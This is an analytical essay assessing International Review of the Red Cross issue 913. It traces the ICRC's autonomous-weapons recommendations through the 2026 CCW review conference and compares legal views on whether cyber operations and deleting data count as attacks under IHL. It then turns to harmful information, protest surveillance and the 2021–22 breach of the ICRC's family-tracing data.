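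A Harpy that its operators cannot call back doesn't meet the requirement for supervision and timely intervention. The 2021 text calls for "a combination" of limits, so a treaty based on it might accept strict limits on area and time instead. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC said more specifically that where supervision and deactivation are not feasible, the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it once it no longer serves its purpose.

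### Did issue 913 influence the recommendations?

Sauer's article went online only fourteen weeks before the recommendations, and the full issue less than eight, so any influence on them probably had to come through manuscripts.

The background paper that the ICRC published with its recommendations has eighteen footnotes, none of which cites a signed article from issue 913. Most refer to UN documents and the ICRC's earlier work. The other sources include Human Rights Watch, the NGO Article 36, open letters from AI researchers, Google's AI principles and one academic chapter, about the ICRC's role in weapons treaties. Four notes cite the SIPRI report, and one cites the AI paper under its original date of June 2019.

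Two texts in issue 913, one of them included only in summary, therefore contributed to the recommendations. But the ICRC worked from the originals, which it would have had even if the issue had never been published.

The limits in the third recommendation closely follow the three kinds of control. The ban on targeting people goes back to a 2018 ICRC report, which suggested that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether. The clearest change in 2021 was that the ICRC asked for binding law. Sauer had argued for that, but so had many states and campaigners, and the ICRC mentions those states in its background paper.

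The wording of the position and background paper also doesn't suggest that they drew on the signed articles. They don't use Sauer's standard, "meaningful human control", or mention algorithmic bias, which is Milaninia's subject. They allow for policy standards and good practice alongside a treaty, which resembles Gill's approach, but the CCW was already discussing such measures.

The lack of footnotes to the signed articles doesn't entirely rule out their influence. In position papers, institutions tend to cite themselves and official documents, and a lawyer may be persuaded by an article without citing it. Still, everything distinctive in the recommendations has a source outside the signed articles, and there is no evidence that those articles changed anything.

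The 2021 position later appeared in the Review, but in issue 915, which was on non-state armed groups. Cambridge University Press put the ICRC (2021) text online on 17 November 2021.

### One duty or several prohibitions

Sauer and the ICRC both want binding law. Sauer proposes a positive duty to keep human control, with requirements that vary by weapon, while the ICRC proposes two prohibitions and a set of limits.

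Sauer and the ICRC often reach the same result. Both accept a frigate's guns firing by themselves at incoming missiles. For a tank in a city, Sauer would require a person to trigger every shell. The ICRC would prohibit the tank's gun from targeting people by itself. Its limit on situations of use would also keep an autonomous gun out of a city full of civilians, even if the gun fired only at other tanks.

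They differ more over vehicles with people inside. A drone that attacks tanks will kill their crews, but its target profile describes a tank, so the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people doesn't cover it. The SIPRI report had noted that the ethical concerns might extend to inhabited targets such as aircraft, vehicles and buildings. If it violates a soldier's dignity for a machine to select that soldier for death, it is hard to see why being inside a tank should change this. The ICRC has a better legal reason for the distinction, because a soldier on foot may surrender while a working tank remains a military objective, although its crew can surrender too.

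The prohibitions have a practical advantage. A lawyer reviewing a new weapon can check whether its target profile describes a person, whereas judging "control" requires evidence of what the operator knew and could do. But they don't solve the problem of inspection. According to the ICRC, remote-controlled sentry guns at some borders and bases already select human targets by themselves, then wait for a person to authorise fire. A software upgrade or a change of doctrine could remove the need for authorisation.

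### The call for a treaty by 2026

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called on states to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026, as Global Issues reported in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* reports that 152 states then voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject.

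The ICRC has kept its recommendations and made some of them stricter. In 2021 it recommended limiting targets, for example to military objectives by nature. By 2025 it wanted new rules to restrict autonomous weapons to such objectives.

The ICRC set out the legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and since reissued with an executive summary. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to make sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, whereas one who fires an ordinary weapon has to assess only one attack. Assessing every possible strike may be feasible for one afternoon over an empty stretch of sea, but in a city there are soon too many for anyone to assess. The limits on area, time and targets are meant to keep that number manageable.

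Opponents of a treaty can also use this argument, asking why states need new law if existing law already demands so much. The ICRC answers that developers and commanders need clear rules, and that without them, practice may gradually weaken the protection that IHL gives. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the best test of this disagreement, because no general IHL rule expressly forbids such weapons. In August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. A ban would therefore still come before such use, as the ban on blinding lasers did.

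Meanwhile, states at the CCW had been working on a draft under a Dutch chair. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70.

The draft of summer 2026 partly met the 2021 recommendations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and its detailed requirements for human judgement and control. But the draft did not ban targeting people, and the drafters had removed an earlier provision restricting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps. Its ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons",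 wording close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine, and any others whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that most others support.

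Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of the drafting, though he clearly favours a treaty. A majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three both phrases had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

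Løvold describes both Russia and the United States as gradually weakening the text, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as these two. In earlier rounds of the talks, American diplomats argued that existing IHL provides the right framework and that autonomy can help armed forces comply with it and reduce harm to civilians. Russia has long maintained that existing IHL is sufficient. The ICRC agrees with both governments that IHL already applies, but it doesn't think general rules are enough for weapons whose users don't choose the specific target.

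A binding protocol is still possible under the decision, because an "instrument" can become one, but Russia and the United States can each block it. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". None of the ICRC's three recommendations had become a new treaty rule by the end of the year it and Guterres had set as the deadline.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The ICRC had already said in 2025 that it would support a binding instrument in whichever forum states chose. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines went outside the CCW in the 1990s and got a treaty, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined it.

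## Cyber operations, harmful information and humanitarian data

Russia has resisted new law on autonomous weapons, yet in 2011 it published a draft convention with new rules for cyberspace. The cyber debate had made less progress than the one on autonomous weapons by 2020, when several states still didn't want the UN to say even that IHL applies to cyber operations.

Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), in *Twenty years on*, argue that IHL already protects civilians against cyber operations in armed conflict. How well it does so depends largely on how states interpret the words "attack" and "object" in Additional Protocol I. They acknowledge that cyber operations had not yet caused major human harm when they wrote, although NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, had cost businesses well over $1 billion. They worry most about operations against hospitals and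 electricity and water supplies.

### Whether IHL applies at all

Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, which would make little sense if IHL covered only old ones. The International Court of Justice also said in 1996 that IHL applies to all weapons, including future ones.

China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Russia, among others, feared that discussing the laws of cyber war would legitimise it. Gisel and colleagues reply that the UN Charter governs whether a state may use force, while IHL limits what every party does once fighting starts. For example, a rule against bombing hospitals doesn't authorise the war. Their argument is legally correct, but it doesn't entirely answer the political worry that detailed rules make cyber war seem normal.

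IHL applies only in armed conflict, so it doesn't cover criminals who hack a hospital for ransom in peacetime. When hackers hide their identity, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an operation was connected to an armed conflict, and therefore whether IHL applies, though the hackers themselves know and can work out which rules bind them.

### When disabling a system is an attack

Many of IHL's most important protections for civilians apply only to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". States that have taken a position agree that a cyber operation is an attack if it kills, injures or causes physical damage. They disagree about operations that disable a system without physically damaging it.

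Denmark's military manual does not count a cyber operation as an attack if it causes only temporary failures and no physical damage. The United States treats reversible or temporary effects as a sign that an operation isn't an attack. France counts an operation as an attack if the equipment no longer provides its service and the victim has to act to restore it. The ICRC counts any operation designed to disable a computer or network. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but unofficial restatement of the law, records a split among its experts. Most counted an operation as an attack only if physical parts had to be replaced to get the system working again, while some thought having to reinstall the operating system or particular data was enough.

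Gisel and colleagues defend the ICRC's reading on two grounds. The protocol's definition of a military objective mentions "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture, which suggests that an attack can neutralise a target without damaging it. A narrow reading would also leave civilian power and banking networks outside the main rules. They add that bombing a bridge is an attack even if engineers can repair the bridge. This is a strong answer to the American test. Radio jamming is harder for them to explain, because it also disables equipment but lawyers have traditionally not called it an attack. They concede that the line is less clear in cyber operations.

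As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. The modems were not physically damaged, but many customers needed new ones. Ukrainian forces also used the network, so it may have been a lawful target. Whether the hackers also had to weigh the loss of service to civilians depends on how "attack" is defined.

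A broad definition wouldn't prohibit all such operations. Suppose an attacker wants to cut the power to an underground command bunker. Bombing the substation would black out the district, while a hacker might be able to switch off only selected lines. Gisel and colleagues argue that if hacking is feasible, the duty to take precautions requires the attacker to choose it.

### Whether data are an object

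Most of the Tallinn experts thought data could not be an "object", because a 1987 ICRC commentary describes objects as visible and tangible. Gisel and colleagues answer that the commentary distinguished objects from aims and purposes, and did not address intangible property. They also cite the ICRC's argument that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection. But they do not themselves say that all civilian data are objects.

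Suppose that, in a war between two states, military hackers delete the patient records of a city's hospitals and leave the computers running. The general rules give different answers:

- If an attack requires physical harm and data are not objects, which is roughly Denmark's view, the deletion is an attack only if the hackers can expect it to hurt someone. It might, for example, leave doctors unaware of a patient's allergy.
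- If loss of function is enough, as France holds, the deletion is probably an attack even if no patient suffers. A records system without records no longer does its job, and staff have to restore them.
- If data are objects, as Norway's manual holds, the hackers have destroyed civilian property and broken the rule of distinction. Merely copying the files would still not be an attack.
- If only the data that make machines work are objects, a distinction proposed by the legal scholar Heather Harrison Dinniss, deleting the hospital's software counts but deleting the patient files doesn't.

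In this case, however, the hackers break the law under every interpretation. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical facilities, and Gisel and colleagues take this to prohibit deleting or altering medical data, whether or not doing so counts as an attack. Even copying the data could be unlawful, for example if hackers look up an enemy commander's clinic appointment so that soldiers can ambush him on the way.

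The disagreement matters more for the same city's pension records, which have no special protection. On the narrowest reading, hackers could erase them without triggering the rules on attacks, provided they didn't expect this to physically harm anyone.

As a fallback, Gisel and colleagues rely on Article 48 of the protocol, which requires parties to direct their "operations", a wider term than attacks, only against military objectives. They think this article, alone or with related ones, prohibits operations designed solely to cut civilians off from the internet. But Norway's manual allows cyber operations short of an attack to be aimed at civilians, and the United States has never joined the protocol.

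### Huang and Ying's Chinese perspective

Zhixiong Huang and Yaohui Ying present *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context* as the first paper by Chinese scholars specifically on this subject. They don't speak for their government, and are frank about its reluctance to discuss IHL in cyberspace. China fears an arms race and thinks developing countries will have little say over the rules. But Huang and Ying suspect the government may also be delaying until it has worked out a position.

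Much of Huang and Ying's article is about which people an enemy may target, a question Gisel and colleagues barely discuss. Traditional tests for combatants include wearing a distinctive sign and carrying arms openly, neither of which helps when the enemy sees only a network connection. Huang and Ying would concentrate on whether a group has a responsible command, obeys IHL and belongs to a party to the conflict. Most groups of patriotic hackers would fail the requirement of responsible command, since their members can leave whenever they like.

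Such hackers are usually civilians, so the question is whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, they are doing so only if they cause the harm in "one causal step". Huang and Ying find this too strict for cyber operations and would ask whether the harm was a natural and foreseeable result. They apply their test to a seven-step model of a cyber attack and conclude that direct participation probably begins at the fifth step, when the hacker installs the malicious program. That is hard to defend, because a hacker who chooses a dam's control system at the first step may already foresee the flood. A looser causal test also makes more civilians targetable, which fits badly with Huang and Ying's aim of protecting civilians as much as possible.

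They agree with Gisel and colleagues that IHL applies and that a network component becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its loss would give the attacker a definite advantage. Both articles point out that destroying one cable or router may bring little advantage because data can take another route.

Huang and Ying go slightly further on data, saying outright that at least essential civilian data should count as objects because the meaning of the word changes over time. The protocol's French text uses *bien*, which can include intangible property, although the Chinese term suggests something that occupies space. Huang and Ying reject the argument of Zhu Yanxin, of China's National Defence University, that data can be a military objective without being an object, because this would leave no test of which data an enemy may attack.

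The clearest difference is over the meaning of "attack". Huang and Ying adopt the Tallinn Manual's definition, which requires injury, death, damage or destruction, and don't argue for including loss of function alone. Combined with their view of data, this oddly means that deleting the pension records would be an attack, but blocking access to them for a month might not be.

Both articles draw on the ICRC's *International humanitarian law and cyber operations during armed conflicts* (2019), the position paper reprinted in the issue. The ICRC submitted it to two UN groups and asked states to interpret IHL so that it protects civilian data and spares civilian infrastructure from significant disruption. Gisel and colleagues say they are expanding on the paper, and Huang and Ying call their own view of data basically in line with it, so the agreement among the three texts is not independent.

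### What states have agreed since

In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming IHL, apparently to satisfy states such as China. The next group failed to reach agreement in 2017. In May 2021, two months after issue 913 went online, another group named IHL, noted that it applies only in armed conflict, and called for more study of how and when its principles apply.

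In October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the movement's own organisations, adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from the human cost of digital activities in war. The resolution also covers medical services and humanitarian work. The ICRC called the agreement significant, but told a UN working group that states still needed a common understanding of what it meant for medical or humanitarian data.

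That working group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The report cleared the way for the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes as a permanent forum open to all states. The report didn't settle the meaning of "attack" or "object". In *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper for the new forum, the ICRC was still asking states to agree on the legal limits.

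In 2020, Gisel and colleagues could find only a few governments that had explained their views, whereas Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states with published positions. This increase has not brought more agreement. Israel said in December 2020 that only tangible things are objects and that loss of function alone is not enough for an attack. Costa Rica took the opposite view on both points in 2023.

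States also remain divided over whether cyberspace needs new law. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, China has consistently favoured new legal instruments for cyberspace, while the EU insists on existing law as the foundation. The two aims can be compatible. Russia's 2011 draft convention, for example, stated that IHL limits the means of "information warfare". The ICRC accepts either route as long as negotiations don't weaken existing protection. A treaty that used "attack" without defining it would not solve the main problem.

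China has since shifted its position slightly. In 2024, it and five other states launched an initiative with the ICRC to strengthen political support for IHL. Free Malaysia Today's *Red Cross convenes global meeting on international law abuses* (2025) reported plans for a high-level meeting in 2026. A document on upholding IHL in digital operations was still forthcoming in July 2026.

### Information as a danger to civilians

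Hackers can harm civilians by disabling networks, and so can people who use networks to spread harmful information. Delphine van Solinge, the ICRC's adviser on digital risks, discusses harmful information in her joint interview with Marelli. People in war use their phones to find relatives and learn where they can get help, and a family that believes a false report of a safe road may drive into the fighting. Hate speech can expose people to violence, and rumours about an aid organisation can keep its staff away from those who need them.

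IHL restricts only some harmful information. Gisel and colleagues note that propaganda aimed at civilians is generally lawful, but parties may not encourage violations of IHL or threaten violence mainly to spread terror. A false rumour about a clinic's vaccines might break neither rule and still cause deaths.

Accurate information about suffering often brings little help. Andrew Hoskins rejects the usual explanation, "compassion fatigue", and argues that outrage amplified by algorithms has become a substitute for action. People share and "like" images of a war so quickly that they resemble a mass movement, but this may have little effect on the war.

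The psychologist Paul Slovic, whom Hoskins interviewed, has published evidence that partly supports this. After newspapers printed the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who drowned in 2015, donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose sharply, then fell back within weeks. Hoskins's argument is compatible with van Solinge's, because a few people acting on a rumour can endanger a village, while ending a war takes sustained pressure from many.

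Ilia Siatitsa, a lawyer at the campaign group Privacy International, examines how governments monitor and disrupt communications during protests. Police use facial recognition, internet shutdowns and fake mobile towers, which trick nearby phones into connecting and reveal who is there. Courts and lawyers mostly treat these measures as interference with privacy or free expression. Siatitsa argues that they also infringe freedom of assembly, which protects people acting together. The difference matters when someone stays at home for fear of being identified, because this makes the protest smaller even though the police have collected no data about that person.

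Her examples are mainly about peacetime, but her argument is also useful in civil wars. Gisel and colleagues' fallback against internet disruption depends on a protocol for international conflicts, so people whose own government cuts off their internet access may need to rely on human rights law.

### Marelli's proposals and the 2022 breach

Massimo Marelli argues in *Hacking humanitarians* that aid organisations are no longer bystanders in cyberspace, because their work now depends on it. He wants them to map their "cyber perimeter", the digital boundaries within which they operate. They can then spend limited money where it is most needed and adapt how they talk to governments and armed groups. For example, an organisation negotiating safe passage for its trucks would also ask the parties not to interfere with its servers.

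Eight months after the issue went online, hackers broke into servers holding data for Restoring Family Links, the Red Cross and Red Crescent service that looks for missing people. The breach, which the ICRC disclosed in January 2022, affected more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. Devex's *The 4 cyberwarfare risks facing aid groups in Ukraine* reports that the ICRC concluded the hackers had been inside its systems and were able to copy and export the data. The ICRC found no evidence that they had deleted or published any.

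The ICRC later gave an unusually candid account of the breach. The hackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a known flaw in an outside company's login software, which the ICRC had not patched in time. New monitoring software found the intruders after 70 days, and the ICRC said that keeping its systems separate had stopped them from going further.

This supports Marelli's case for treating suppliers' products as part of the perimeter. But the more immediate failure was in routine maintenance, because an update had not been installed, and a map would not have fixed that. After the breach, Marelli's *The SolarWinds hack* returned to the problem of dependence on new technologies, using a case in which hackers had hidden malicious code in a software company's own updates. Organisations therefore have to install updates quickly and also guard against the chance that an update is malicious.

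Dialogue has limits as well. The hackers had written code specifically for the ICRC's servers, so they knew whose systems they were entering. The ICRC has not publicly identified them, so it is unclear whether the breach was linked to an armed conflict and whether IHL applied. Even if IHL applied, copying files is not an attack under any of the readings above. The ICRC would have to rely on the special protection for humanitarian work, which Gisel and colleagues think covers the data it needs. Some governments have been wary of going further. In 2019, according to Devex, the United States opposed wording that would have formally restricted what states do with family-tracing data.

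Rodenhäuser, Staehelin and Marelli (2022), in *Safeguarding humanitarian organizations from digital threats*, say that the ban on attacking aid operations must also apply online. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable version of the red cross on a hospital roof, and the ICRC (2026) scheduled the launch of the project's second phase for July 2026. The emblem could help military hackers who want to obey the law recognize protected systems, and it could stop self-spreading programs from entering marked systems if they were programmed to avoid them. It would have done little against the 2021 intruders, and it might help other intruders find marked systems.

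Collecting less data would reduce the damage from the next breach, but a tracing service can't cut back very much because it has to identify the people it is looking for.
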